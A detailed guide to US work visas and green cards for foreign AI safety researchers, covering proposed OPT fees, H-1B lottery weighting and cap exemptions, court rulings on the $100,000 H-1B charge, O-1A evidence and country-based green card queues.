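On 8 October 2026, DHS proposed charging schools $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one, including the STEM extension. The school would have to pay before recommending the student for OPT, and could recover the money from that student, all its students or an employer. The public comment period closed on 9 November with nearly 9,000 comments, according to *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (Alonso, 2026). As of late November, the fee is only a proposal.

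A final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, so DHS would have to publish it by 15 December 2026 for it to affect Linh's application on 13 February 2027. That would be unusually fast. DHS took almost 11 months to publish the final version of the four-year limit it proposed in August 2025. At that pace, Linh would start OPT before the fee took effect but would probably face the $30,000 fee for her extension in 2028. She should still ask her school to recommend her on the first possible day.

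The table shows the cost of employing one graduate for three years. It uses the $470 online filing fee and the $400 that the University of Minnesota charges for a STEM extension request, according to its *New Fee for STEM OPT Extension and Academic Training Update Applications*.

| | Now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| USCIS fee for OPT | $470 | $470 |
| Federal charge to the school for OPT | $0 | $70,000 |
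| USCIS fee for the STEM extension | $470 | $470 |
| Federal charge to the school for the extension | $0 | $30,000 |
| School's own charge, at Minnesota | $400 | $400 |
| Total | $1,340 | $101,340 |

If the employer pays the whole charge and Linh earns $156,000 a year, the San Francisco salary used earlier, the $100,000 would add 21% to the cost of three years' salary. If she stayed for only the first year, the $70,000 would add 45% to the cost of that year's salary.

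The bill could be higher. If her school refused CPT and she used some of her OPT for an internship during the degree, that would create a third period and add another $30,000. DHS asked for comments on a version that would charge $70,000 again when a student starts OPT after a higher degree, which would affect people who worked between a US master's and a doctorate. Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026) describes a separate proposal under which an employer that won the H-1B lottery might also owe $103,265. Universities and research nonprofits outside the lottery would not pay the $103,265.

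Few universities could absorb the fee. *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training* (Shen, 2026), a US Chamber of Commerce submission, cites research showing that universities net about $13,700 a year on an international master's student. Doctoral students are even less likely to bring in money, since their departments usually pay them.

Employers would also have reason to hesitate, because the fee would not be tied to a particular job and a graduate could leave a month after the employer paid $70,000. Schools could request a refund only if USCIS had not issued the work permit, and SEVP could refuse, according to National Law Review's *DHS Proposes Significant New OPT Fees for F-1 Students*. A company like Anthropic could take that risk for a researcher it badly wanted, but a safety nonprofit with five staff would more likely hire someone who already had a green card. A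 graduate still looking for work might find nobody willing to pay the fee.

### Fraud and displaced workers

DHS has evidence of abuse. In May 2026 it said that more than 10,000 foreign students claimed to work for "highly suspect employers", and investigators found empty buildings at addresses where hundreds of them supposedly worked (de Guzman, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes $70K Fee for International Students to Work in U.S*). The department argues that a large fee would make schools more careful about whom they recommend.

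The Institute for Progress calculates that the suspect cases make up about 3% of people on OPT, and DHS has not established that all of them are fraudulent. The institute suggests barring suspect employers instead. Investigators looked for recently formed companies and for home addresses listed as the workplace of hundreds of students. A new safety nonprofit run from its founder's flat shares some of these features, so it should keep good records of its staff's work. Even so, proving that its one graduate does real research would be much easier than finding $100,000.

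The American Council on Education objects that the fee does not distinguish honest students and schools from dishonest ones. DHS's own forecast also weakens its argument. The forecast assumes that the fee will reduce OPT use only among non-STEM graduates. If that is right, the fee will not shrink the STEM part of the programme that DHS says it struggles to police.

The claim about US workers rests on two arguments, that OPT supplies cheap labour and that it adds competition for jobs. DHS says employers use OPT to get around the annual limit on H-1B visas. Participation rose from roughly 120,000 to 294,000 in the decade to 2024–25, according to Higher Ed Dive, but growth alone does not show that any American lost a job. Employers pay no Social Security or Medicare tax on many foreign students, which can save them 7.65% of pay and gives the cheap-labour argument some support. But the exemption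 normally covers only a student's first five calendar years in the country, so it would not apply to Linh.

In reply, Shen cites a 2026 study that found the STEM extension increased the number of US students earning STEM degrees, and another that linked the extension to new businesses and more demand for skilled US workers. The Chamber represents companies that hire these graduates, so it has an interest in the result. Both findings are about overall effects, so some Americans could still have lost out to a foreign graduate.

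Universities have stronger evidence that the fee would drive students away, although the size of the effect is very uncertain. One economic estimate is that OPT participation would fall by 23% to 99%, depending on who pays the fee. In an Institute for Progress survey of 734 current and former international students, 69% said they probably or definitely would not have enrolled with the fee in place, as reported in Hindustan Times' *$100,000 OPT fees could shut international students out of post-study work*. Students who oppose the fee had a reason to exaggerate, and the Institute opposes it too.

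Employers' actual response to an earlier charge is a better guide. After the government imposed a $100,000 charge on some H-1B petitions in September 2025, initial filings for workers abroad fell by more than 90%. Employers could often avoid that charge by hiring someone already in the United States, so the OPT fee might have a smaller effect. Still, DHS's assumption that STEM graduates would not respond to the fee at all looks very unlikely.

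The fee would also face a legal challenge. A court struck down the H-1B charge in June 2026 as a tax that only Congress could impose, and Shen argues that the OPT fee has the same defect because the money would go to the Treasury instead of paying for the programme. DHS relies on its power to set the conditions of a student's stay, which an appeals court recognized when it upheld OPT itself. The Center for Immigration Studies, which wants less immigration, argues in *OPT Needs to End* that the programme's expansions in 2008 and 2016 defied Congress.

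OPT might change even if a court strikes down the fee. DHS says in its proposal that without the fees it "may shut down the program entirely".

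## Getting an H-1B visa

The H-1B is the usual next step for graduates who want to stay in the United States after OPT. An employer can also use it to hire someone directly from abroad.

### From job offer to start date

The job must be a "specialty occupation", which normally means it requires at least a bachelor's degree in a field directly related to the work. A research engineering job that calls for a computer science degree should qualify, but an operations job open to graduates in any subject probably won't. Self-taught researchers can count experience instead of a degree, but USCIS usually treats three years of skilled work as one year of university, so someone who never went to university would need about 12 years of skilled work.

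Before petitioning, the employer files a labour condition application with the US Department of Labor, stating the job, location and salary. The employer promises to pay at least the prevailing wage, an official estimate of what similar workers earn in that area, or what it pays its own similar staff if that is higher. The department normally processes the application in about seven working days.

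Most employers must also win a place under an annual limit. The calendar for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, comes mainly from EB-5 Insights (2026), a legal blog.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 to 19 March | Employers register candidates online, for $215 each |
| 31 March | USCIS announces that it has finished selecting |
| 1 April to 30 June | Employers of selected candidates file petitions |
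| 17 July | Limit reached |
| 1 October | Earliest start date |

USCIS may reject or deny a petition if the occupation or wage differs from the registration and the employer can't explain why, as Hindustan Times' *H-1B lottery changes from October 1* reports. Duane Morris' *FY 2027 H-1B Lottery* (2026) also warns employers to keep the two filings consistent. If a nonprofit registers someone at $160,000, then loses a grant and cuts the salary before filing the petition, it could lose the visa.

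Missing the March registration delays an H-1B start by a year. If a startup offers Meera a job in April 2027, it can't register her until March 2028, and she can't start until October 2028. Linh could work on OPT in the meantime, but Meera would have to wait abroad or work remotely.

USCIS approves H-1B status for up to three years at a time and six in total. Days spent outside the US don't count toward the six years. A worker whose green card case is far enough along can stay longer, but others must leave for a year before they can start another six years. USCIS normally counts each person against the annual limit only once, so a worker who has already won a place can change employers without entering the lottery again, as Business Standard's *H-1B costs soar, prompting Indian IT companies to rethink US hiring* (2026) notes. The new employer still has to file a petition.

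### The limit and the weighted lottery

The H-1B limit is 65,000 people a year, plus 20,000 with a master's degree or higher from a US university. It was unchanged on 1 December 2026, when Business Standard's *H-1B visa cap* (2026) reported that Congressman Nick LaLota wanted Congress to lower it.

Until 2026, USCIS chose among registrations at random. A rule in force since 27 February 2026 gives people with higher salaries more entries in the draw, from one at wage Level I to four at Level IV. The employer determines the level by comparing the salary with a government survey of pay for the same occupation in the same area. Level I starts at roughly the 17th percentile and Level IV at roughly the 67th.

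The number of entries depends on pay, not seniority, so a junior researcher with a very high salary can get four. If two employers register the same person at different levels, USCIS uses the lower one. A nonprofit that registers Linh at Level I as a favour could therefore leave her with one entry instead of the four she would have had through a company.

### Odds for a low and a high salary

Before the first weighted H-1B lottery, DHS forecast a 15% chance of selection at wage Level I and 61% at Level IV. The actual odds were probably better, because far fewer people entered. According to Press Trust of India's *H-1B registrations down; more approvals for higher degrees, salaries*, USCIS counted 211,600 registrations for fiscal year 2027, down from 343,981 the year before. Level I registrations made up 17.7% of those selected.

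These counts do not include the number of people selected or the number of registrations at each level, so estimating the odds requires an assumption. USCIS selects more than 85,000 people because some never file and others are refused. Suppose it selected 100,000, of whom 17,700 were at Level I.

If each entry had a 30% chance of selection, there must have been about 59,000 registrations at Level I and 152,600 at higher levels. USCIS selected 82,300 of the higher-level registrations, or 54%. A Level II registration, with two entries, would have had a 51% chance, and a Level IV registration, with four, a 76% chance. The 54% average therefore fits if most of the higher-level registrations were at Level II, which is plausible. A 20% chance per entry doesn't fit, because USCIS would have had to select 67% of the registrations above Level I, when even those at Level IV would have had only a 59%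 chance.

The table shows the full range that fits the official counts, and the same calculation for 120,000 selections, roughly the previous year's number.

| If USCIS selected | Chance at Level I | Chance at Level IV |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people | 22% to 31% | 63% to 78% |
| 120,000 people | 28% to 39% | 73% to 86% |

The calculation doesn't include the separate draw for the extra 20,000 places. That draw gives people with a US doctorate, such as Linh, a better chance than others at the same wage level. Holders of US advanced degrees made up 71.5% of those selected, up from 57% the year before.

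Manifest Law, an immigration firm, reports that USCIS selected 24.5% of its clients at Level I, 50.0% at Level II, 69.2% at Level III and 65.2% at Level IV. One firm's clients may not be typical, and the lower rate at Level IV than at Level III suggests that some groups were small. Still, its Level I and Level IV figures fall within the range for 100,000 selections.

Entering the lottery more than once narrows the gap in odds between wage levels. With a 30% chance per entry, Linh's chance of winning at least one of three lotteries would be about 66% at Level I, 88% at Level II and 99% at Level IV.

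The next lottery, in March 2027, could be harder to win. A $100,000 charge on hiring from abroad, described below, led many large employers to submit fewer registrations in 2026, and some may submit more again if the charge stays blocked. Infosys, an Indian technology company, cut its registrations from 8,886 to 759, according to Financial Express' *H-1B $100,000 fee hits TCS, Infosys as consular petitions fall 91%*. Microsoft, which hires more people already in the United States, went from 3,640 to 2,481.

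### Modestly paid researchers

The case for weighting the lottery by salary is that salary is a rough measure of skill and that employers shouldn't use scarce visas for cheap labour. But salary is a poor measure of skill in AI safety, where a researcher may turn down a company's offer and work at a nonprofit for much less. The lottery would then give her fewer entries for the same skills.

Suppose Level I for her occupation in San Francisco starts at $120,000, Level II at $155,000 and Level IV at $225,000. These thresholds are invented, but the real ones are public. A nonprofit offering $150,000 gets her one entry, while a company offering $230,000 gets her four. Another $5,000 from the nonprofit could double her entries and raise her chance of selection from about 30% to 51%. Small employers should check the thresholds before they register anyone. They also need to budget for the raise,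 because they must actually pay it and may have to raise the pay of colleagues in similar jobs.

The wage level also depends on location. A salary that reaches only Level I in San Francisco might reach Level II or III in a cheaper city. But the researcher would have to work there, and her employer would usually have to file an amended petition before moving her to another metropolitan area.

Many nonprofit research organizations can avoid the H-1B lottery, so its weighting does not affect them. Weighting is a bigger problem for small safety companies and for nonprofits that mainly campaign, make grants or run events.

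### Employers outside the annual limit

The H-1B limit does not apply to universities, nonprofits formally related to or affiliated with them, nonprofit research organizations or government research organizations. These employers can petition at any time of year and choose a start date other than 1 October. The job must still qualify, and the employer must file a labour condition application.

A nonprofit research organization must show that it is tax-exempt and that basic or applied research is one of its fundamental activities. Until January 2025, research had to be its main activity. The change helps organizations that also train fellows or advise governments. Research in the social sciences and humanities counts, so both AI governance institutes and technical laboratories can qualify.

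Tax exemption alone does not make a nonprofit a research organization, since charities that do no research, such as food banks, also have it. A new safety nonprofit could support its case with published papers, a research agenda, staff job descriptions and a budget showing how much it spends on research. It may need extra time for its first petition in case USCIS questions whether it qualifies. Small groups that operate under another charity's legal status may not qualify, because that charity is usually the legal employer and may not count as a research organization.

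Company laboratories do not qualify for the exemption, however much research they publish, because they operate for profit. OpenAI reportedly hired several people through the exemption while it was a charity, but the company that now employs its researchers cannot use it. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit in Berkeley, reportedly used it too. Company employees can qualify under a narrow exception if they spend at least half their time working at a qualifying institution and supporting its mission, such as a researcher based in a university laboratory.

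An exempt job does not give a researcher a place under the annual limit. If Linh spends three years at a research nonprofit and then gets an offer from Anthropic, she has to win the lottery before she can move there full time on an H-1B. But a company can register her every March while she keeps her nonprofit job, so losing the lottery would not force her to leave the country. We suggest that someone who would be equally happy at either kind of organization start with the exempt one.

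Job seekers should ask a nonprofit whether USCIS has approved a cap-exempt petition from it before, because "we sponsor visas" could mean that it will enter them in the lottery.

### Two jobs at once

A researcher who has H-1B status through an exempt job, such as one at a university, can also work for a company without winning the lottery. The company can file a second petition for concurrent work, and the annual limit does not apply to that petition while the exempt job continues. For example, the researcher could spend ten hours a week in a university laboratory and thirty at a safety startup.

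Each employer has to file its own paperwork and pay the required wage for the hours the researcher works there. The rules set no minimum number of hours for the cap-exempt job, but it has to be real work that meets the usual H-1B requirements. A nominal job would be risky for the researcher and both employers.

Her job at the company depends on her job at the university. If the grant that funds her ten hours at the university ends, she also loses the basis for her thirty hours at the company, and USCIS can revoke the company's approval. A startup that hires a key researcher this way should therefore keep entering her in the lottery.

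### The $100,000 charge on hiring from abroad

On 19 September 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment with certain new H-1B petitions. It took effect two days later. The administration said the payment would curb abuse and protect US workers, especially in science and technology.

The $100,000 charge applied to petitions for people who would have to collect a visa abroad. It did not apply when a worker already in the United States changed to H-1B status, so an employer would have owed it for Meera but not for Linh. Research nonprofits and universities had to pay it too, even though they are exempt from the annual limit. Ordinary H-1B fees are usually between $2,000 and $5,000, according to Hindustan Times' *US court rejects Trump administration bid to revive $100,000 H-1B visa fee*.

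Only about 85 employers paid the $100,000 H-1B fee between September 2025 and February 2026, according to a Center for Immigration Studies count cited in Financial Express' *Can Trump reinstate the $100,000 H-1B fee?* That fits the drop of more than 90% in initial filings for people abroad.

Courts disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B fee was legal. In December 2025, a federal court in Washington ruled against the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, holding that the president's power over the entry of foreigners covered the fee. The case was still under appeal in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026).

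Twenty states, led by California, brought a separate case in Massachusetts. On 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for them and struck down the charge nationwide. The main issue was whether the president's power to restrict entry includes the power to charge for it. Sorokin held that the payment was a tax designed to raise revenue, and that Congress had not given the president power to impose one. He also found that federal agencies had skipped the required public comment process. National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) reports that he did not add a permanent injunction because he considered it unnecessary.

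USCIS kept collecting the payment for several more weeks under a temporary stay. On 24 July, the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, refused to suspend Sorokin's ruling during the government's appeal. It relied on a 1989 Supreme Court decision that requires Congress to clearly authorize officials to impose financial burdens, whether those are called fees or taxes. The government had not explained why that standard did not apply. The appeal is still undecided, but the refusal suggests the government has a difficult case.

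The original proclamation was due to expire after a year, but Trump renewed it on 18 September 2026. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reports that the new version lasts through September 2027. Despite the renewal, employers do not currently have to pay the charge. Legal 500's *Nora Katz Outlines H-1B Fee Considerations For Healthcare Employers* (2026) reported on 19 November that several courts had blocked it and that USCIS was barred from collecting it.

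A research nonprofit that wants to hire someone from abroad can file without waiting for March, and should probably do so soon because a higher court could restore the charge. A company that has to go through the lottery can register a candidate in March 2027 for $215 and decide whether to file once it knows the cost. Employers that have already paid the charge should keep their receipts in case the courts allow refunds.

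Travel is risky for people changing status inside the United States. If Linh leaves while USCIS is considering her change to H-1B status, she will normally abandon that request and have to get a visa abroad. Her employer might then owe the $100,000 fee if the government resumes collecting it.

### The proposed $103,265 fee

In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a $103,265 fee for every H-1B petition under the annual limit, including petitions for people with US advanced degrees. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) says employers would pay it when they file, on top of all other charges. The public had 30 days from 25 August to comment. Pabian Law (2026) still described the fee as a proposal on 13 November, so employers do not have to pay it.

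The two charges would affect different hires.

| Hire | $100,000 charge, now blocked | $103,265 fee, only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Linh, in the United States, by a company | No | Yes |
| Linh, in the United States, by a research nonprofit | No | No |
| Meera, in India, by a company | Yes | Yes |
| Meera, in India, by a research nonprofit | Yes | No |

If both applied, a company hiring Meera would owe $203,265 before ordinary fees and her salary. The new fee alone would be slightly more than the $100,000 proposed for Linh's three years of OPT, and would likewise be hardest on small employers.

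The new fee has a different legal basis. DHS is setting it through ordinary rulemaking, under a law that lets the department recover the cost of immigration services. The fee would raise about $8.8 billion a year if employers still filled all 85,000 places. DHS says the money would help cover the costs of several departments, including Justice, State and Labor.

Sorokin's reasoning could still be used against it. He held that USCIS may charge fees to cover the cost of processing applications but not to raise large amounts of general revenue. A court would have to decide whether the other departments' work is part of the service an H-1B employer pays for.

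DHS also lists a related rulemaking on wage protections for foreign workers. If a final rule raised the prevailing wage levels, a nonprofit would have to pay more to get the same number of lottery entries, and its current salaries might be too low for an H-1B job.

### The order on layoffs

On 18 September 2026, Trump renewed the $100,000 charge and the administration ordered federal agencies to scrutinize H-1B employers that had laid off US workers, according to Law360's *Employers See Moving Targets With H-1B Fee, And New Limits*. Pabian Law advises employers with recent or planned layoffs to take extra care before sponsoring anyone.

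A large technology company could therefore face questions about a safety hire because it cut jobs in an unrelated department. A small nonprofit that let an American researcher go when a grant ended should keep the grant records and both job descriptions so it can show that the new hire is not a replacement.

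## Getting an O-1A visa, a treaty visa or a green card

A researcher who loses the H-1B lottery may still qualify for an O-1A, the work visa for people with extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics. It has no lottery or annual limit, and employers can file at any time of year. Citizens of Canada, Mexico, Australia, Chile and Singapore also have their own work visas. Some researchers can apply for a green card without an employer.

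### What an O-1A petition has to prove

The legal standard sounds forbidding. According to Rutgers' *O-1 Nonimmigrant Visa*, the applicant must have sustained national or international acclaim and belong to the small percentage of people at the very top of the field. Someone without a Nobel Prize or a similar award can try to prove this with at least three of eight kinds of evidence:

- nationally or internationally recognized prizes for excellence
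- membership of associations that require outstanding achievements
- articles about the applicant in professional publications or major media
- judging the work of others in the field
- original contributions of major significance
- scholarly articles
- a critical or essential role at an organization with a distinguished reputation
- a high salary

A petition that meets three criteria with thin evidence can still be denied, because the officer then weighs the whole record and decides whether it shows sustained acclaim.

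The petition also needs an advisory opinion from a peer group or an expert in the field. For a safety researcher, this could be a letter from a professor on university letterhead. According to Nintil, the applicant must still meet the three criteria, however distinguished the letter's author is.

Researchers need an employer or agent to file an O-1A petition for them, according to USCIS's *STEM-Related Petition Trends*. But the O-1A requires neither a degree nor a minimum salary, according to Interstride's *O-1A*, so it can suit self-taught researchers and nonprofits that pay modestly.

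### A researcher two years after her doctorate

Suppose it is May 2029, the rules have not changed, and Linh has lost the H-1B lottery two years in a row. She is on STEM OPT and earns $230,000 on the safety team of a San Francisco AI company. Her employer's lawyer sorts her achievements as follows.

| Evidence | Criterion | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Four papers at major conferences | Scholarly articles | Strong |
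| Three years of reviewing for NeurIPS and ICML | Judging | Strong |
| A testing method that two other laboratories use | Original contributions | Strong if the users confirm it |
| Her job on the safety team | Critical role | Depends on what she did |
| $230,000 salary | High salary | Uncertain |
| A competitive safety fellowship | Prizes | Weak |
| Membership of a computing society | Membership | Weak |
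| A quotation in a newspaper article about AI | Articles about the applicant | Very weak |

Linh can easily meet two criteria with her papers and reviewing. USCIS accepts papers from recognized conferences as well as journals. She needs emails or certificates confirming that she completed her reviews, because an invitation doesn't prove that she did. But thousands of people publish and review at these conferences every year, so neither does much to show that she is at the top of the field.

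The testing method therefore matters most. A useful letter would come from someone at another laboratory who has never worked with her and can explain what their team changed because of the method. If her paper is too new to have citations, an expert can explain why it is important.

Linh's salary may be high enough for four lottery entries and still not count as high for an O-1A. Up to a third of people in her occupation and area could earn more than the Level IV threshold. The lawyer should compare her pay, including any company shares, with that of similar researchers in San Francisco.

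Her fellowship is weak evidence for the prize criterion because the organizers chose people partly for their promise. The Spanish blogger presented a grant from Emergent Ventures, which also funds promising people, as a prize and included a letter from the programme's director. He got the visa, but that does not prove USCIS accepted the grant as a prize. Linh should include the fellowship's acceptance rate and how it selected people, but she should not rely on the fellowship to meet one of her three criteria.

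Interstride suggests that membership of the Association for Computing Machinery could count, but this looks optimistic because ordinary members mainly have to pay a fee. The newspaper quotation barely helps her because the article is not about her or her work.

Linh should build the petition on her papers, her reviewing and her testing method, and add her job as a fourth criterion if her manager can name decisions that depended on her. She has a reasonable case if she gets good letters, but only two of the criteria are safe without them.

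### Forum posts, evaluations and confidential work

Much AI safety work never appears in a journal or at a conference. If a criterion does not readily apply to an occupation, the petitioner can offer evidence of comparable significance instead, according to *USCIS Provides Clarifying Guidance for O-1 Petitions*. Machine learning researchers will find this option harder to use than some policy staff will, because people in machine learning do publish scholarly articles.

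The Spanish blogger submitted his blog posts as publications and never learned whether USCIS accepted them. An influential forum post is probably more useful as evidence of an original contribution than as a publication. The petition could include papers that cite the post, the syllabus of a university course that assigns it, or a letter from a laboratory that adopted its method. The number of upvotes will mean little to an officer who has never heard of the Alignment Forum.

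A researcher whose evaluation of an AI model is unpublished could submit her contract, a redacted summary and any public report that credits her. Adding a letter from the developer explaining what it changed after seeing her results would help most.

If the work is confidential, a manager's letter can describe the researcher's responsibilities and why the work mattered without revealing technical details. The company's lawyer should approve the letter before it goes to the government. Researchers should ask for these letters before they leave a job, while managers still remember the work and have a reason to help. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends collecting evidence from the doctorate onwards because officers expect specific documentation.

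### Approval rates, fees and times

USCIS approved 9,490 O-1A petitions in fiscal year 2023, about 92% of those it completed. That was nearly twice the 4,810 it approved in 2018. More recent figures also include artists and entertainers. From October 2025 to June 2026, USCIS approved 21,321 of 23,417 O-category petitions, or 91%, according to Espinoza Jaen, in *How Many O-1 Visas Are Issued Per Year?*

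USCIS asked for more evidence in 24% of cases and approved 67% of those, compared with about 99% of the rest. A careful first filing is therefore valuable, although the strongest applicants were probably the least likely to be asked for more evidence. These approval rates exclude people whose lawyers advised against filing.

USCIS completes 80% of O-category petitions within about 14.5 months. For another $2,965, it will act within 15 business days, though that action may be a request for more evidence, in which case a new 15-day period starts when the employer replies. Linh's STEM OPT ends on 30 June 2030. Her employer should pay for the faster service, because the decision on a petition filed in May 2029 at normal speed could easily come too late.

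The fee schedule that took effect in April 2024 set the basic government charges at $1,655 for most companies, $830 for companies with 25 or fewer staff and $530 for nonprofits. These charges may have changed since then. Lawyers' fees are extra.

USCIS can approve an O-1A for up to three years at first. The law sets no limit on renewals, but USCIS may grant only one year at a time to continue the same work.

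### Visas for five nationalities

Citizens of five countries can often avoid both the H-1B lottery and the O-1A's demand for acclaim.

| | TN | E-3 | H-1B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens of | Canada and Mexico | Australia | Chile and Singapore |
| Eligible jobs | Professions on a treaty list | Graduate-level specialty occupations | Graduate-level specialty occupations |
| Annual limit | None | 10,500 | 1,400 for Chile, 5,400 for Singapore |
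| Usual maximum stay before renewal | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| May the partner work? | No | Yes | No |

All three are renewable without a fixed limit. The $100,000 H-1B charge did not apply to them.

Canadians can apply for TN status at the border with a job offer letter and proof of their qualifications. Mexicans need a visa from a consulate first. The treaty list includes engineers, mathematicians and computer systems analysts, but not machine learning researchers. An employer therefore has to show that the job belongs to a listed profession, and a job that is mainly programming does not count as systems analysis. The blogger on Nintil heard of someone who qualified as a scientific technician with two years of university and one internship, but technicians must support a professional in certain fields.

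TN status depends on the trade agreement between the US, Canada and Mexico, which was due for review in July 2026, so anyone planning a long stay should check the current TN terms.

For an E-3 or H-1B1, the employer files the same labour condition application as for an H-1B. An applicant abroad can then apply at a consulate without a USCIS petition. The E-3 is particularly good for couples because the partner can work.

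TN and H-1B1 applicants must show that their stay is temporary, so applying for a green card can make it harder to renew their status or return from abroad. Many researchers switch to an H-1B or O-1A before applying.

### Living on a grant

A personal grant does not give a foreign researcher the right to work in the United States, and the funder is not usually her employer. TN holders cannot be self-employed, so a Canadian doing alignment research on a grant would need a US organization to hire her.

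An independent researcher with a strong record could set up a company to file her O-1A petition. USCIS confirmed in January 2025 that a corporation or limited liability company owned by the applicant may file the petition, according to *Updated Policy Manual Guidance on O-1 Nonimmigrants of Extraordinary Ability*. The company needs enough money to pay her. Nintil's older advice was also to give a board the power to dismiss her. A small nonprofit with an independent board could meet both conditions, and a charitable funder may find it easier to support than a company.

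Mondaq connects the January 2025 guidance to President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked that order less than two weeks after the guidance came out, so a founder should check that the guidance is still in effect before relying on it.

A researcher with several part-time contracts could have an agent, rather than an employer, file the O-1A petition. The agent can be a friend, but has to document the contracts and the authority to act for everyone involved. If the work lasts only a few months, USCIS may shorten the visa to match. A grant letter is weaker evidence than a contract because it may not commit anyone to employing the researcher.

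The simplest solution for a researcher with a grant is often for an established nonprofit to hire her with the grant money. If the nonprofit is exempt from the H-1B limit, she also avoids the lottery. She gives up some independence, because the nonprofit has to be a real employer.

The diversity visa, a lottery for green cards, requires no job or research record. A commenter on a 2022 forum post by Andy put the chance of getting one at 0.5% to 1% a year. Most people born in India, China, Brazil, Canada or the United Kingdom could not enter that year. Applicants should check whether registration is open. Winners abroad would still have to wait for the State Department to lift its pause on immigrant visas.

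### Two green cards without an employer

A green card would make all of these arrangements unnecessary, and an independent researcher can file her own petition in two categories.

The EB-1A green card, for people of extraordinary ability, requires three of ten kinds of evidence. The list is close to the one for the O-1A, with two additions for artists and performers. USCIS judges the same evidence more strictly for a green card, as Mondaq's *The Evolving Landscape Of O-1A Visas And EB-1 Petitions* explains, so an O-1A holder may not qualify.

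The other category is the national interest waiver, or EB-2 NIW. An EB-2 green card normally requires a job offer and a labour certification, which tests whether a qualified US worker is available. USCIS can waive both for someone with an advanced degree or exceptional ability who passes a three-part test from *Matter of Dhanasar*, a 2016 decision:

1. The proposed work has substantial merit and national importance.
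2. The applicant is well positioned to advance it.
3. On balance, the United States would benefit from waiving the job offer and labour certification.

For the first part, Linh would need to propose a narrower goal than making AI safe, such as developing tests that detect when a model is hiding a dangerous ability. She could show the work's importance with a letter from a government agency that needs such tests. Her papers, her funding and laboratories' current use of her method would support the second part. For the third, she could argue that her research will benefit many organizations and that tying it to one employer would limit its value.

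Approval rates in both categories have fallen sharply. USCIS approved about 96% of NIW petitions in fiscal year 2022 and 71% in 2024, according to National Law Review's *What Recent USCIS Data Means for EB-2 NIW, EB-1A Petitioners* (2026). The table adds later figures from Beyond Border's *USCIS Releases Q1 FY2026 Case Processing Data* (2026).

| Period | O-1 | EB-1A | EB-2 NIW |
|---|---|---|---|
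| Fiscal year 2025 | 93.9% | 66.9% | 55.2% |
| July to September 2025 | 92.7% | 53.4% | 35.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 91.0% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

By mid-2026 the EB-1A approval rate had dropped to 32%, according to Washington Post figures cited in IBTimes UK's *Rejections Surge for Melania Trump's 'Einstein Visa' Category*. One refused applicant was a technology entrepreneur who had raised more than $60 million.

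Weaker petitions may explain some of the fall in approval rates. NIW filings rose from 14,610 in fiscal year 2021 to 39,810 in 2023, and many of the new applicants may have had less impressive records. But extra weak petitions would not reduce the number of approvals, and EB-1A approvals fell from almost 8,900 in the first nine months of fiscal year 2024 to about 5,200 in the same months of 2026. Officers may have become stricter, or a smaller workforce may have decided fewer cases. The Post could not establish whether the administration had told officers to be tougher.

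Lawyers mostly blame EB-1A denials on the second stage of review, when the officer judges the whole record. Immigration lawyer Kevin Andrews says officers now accept a recent award or membership at the first stage, then call it too recent to prove lasting acclaim (Financial Express, *USCIS using ‘presentation failures’ to deny more EB-1A petitions, says immigration attorney*). Someone two years out of a doctorate is especially likely to face that objection.

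In January 2026, a federal court in Nebraska questioned in *Mukherji v. Miller* whether USCIS had properly adopted this second stage. It ordered the agency to approve a petitioner who had met five of the ten criteria. The ruling applies only to that case, and the government had appealed by May.

Linh's O-1A would let her pursue a green card openly, and being refused one would not by itself end her O-1A status. She could file an NIW petition now and wait to file an EB-1A petition until she has a longer record. A student or TN holder should get legal advice before filing, because even a failed petition is evidence that they want to stay permanently.

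Under the April 2024 fee schedule, someone filing for herself pays $1,015 for the petition and $1,440 for the final green card application inside the United States. If an O-1A holder travels abroad while that final application is pending, she normally abandons it unless she has advance parole, a document that lets her return.

### Why birthplace determines the wait

An approved petition only gives the researcher a place in a queue. Her place depends on her priority date, which is usually the day she or her employer filed the first paperwork. Every month, the State Department publishes cut-off dates, and only people with earlier priority dates can get a green card.

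The table gives the cut-offs for December 2026, as republished by the law firm Visaserve, and how far each was behind on 1 December.

| Country of birth | EB-1A | EB-2 NIW |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1 February 2023 (3 years 10 months) | 1 November 2013 (13 years 1 month) |
| Mainland China | 1 August 2023 (3 years 4 months) | 1 October 2021 (5 years 2 months) |
| Elsewhere | No queue | 1 April 2025 (1 year 8 months) |

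The Indian Express' *US visa bulletin November 2026* (2026) cautions that these gaps do not predict how long a new applicant will wait. For someone born in India, the EB-2 wait could be much longer than 13 years, because the queue has made no net progress since 2022, when Nintil reported that it had reached cases filed in 2014.

The queues exist because the law generally limits each country, whatever its population, to 7% of the family and employment green cards available in a year. The State Department's *Visa Bulletin* (2026) for September put the worldwide employment total for fiscal year 2026 at 186,317, with 28.6% for EB-2. Applying the 7% limit to EB-2 alone gives each country about 3,700 green cards, although countries can sometimes use those that others don't use. Spouses and children count towards the total.

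US law normally puts green card applicants in the queue for the country where they were born, even if they have changed citizenship. An engineer born in Hyderabad who becomes an Australian citizen can get an E-3 visa, but still waits for a green card in the Indian queue. A German citizen born in Shanghai waits in the Chinese queue. The main exception is for married couples, who can use either spouse's country of birth. If Meera's husband had been born in Nepal, she could avoid the Indian queue by applying with him.

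The dates can also move backwards. In June 2026, the EB-2 cut-off for India was 15 January 2014, according to UT Southwestern's *June 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *US Department of State Releases July 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) reported that in July the category became unavailable to people born there. When it reopened, the cut-off was earlier than in June. Most other countries had no EB-2 queue in September but had one by October, which affects people like Linh who were born outside India and China.

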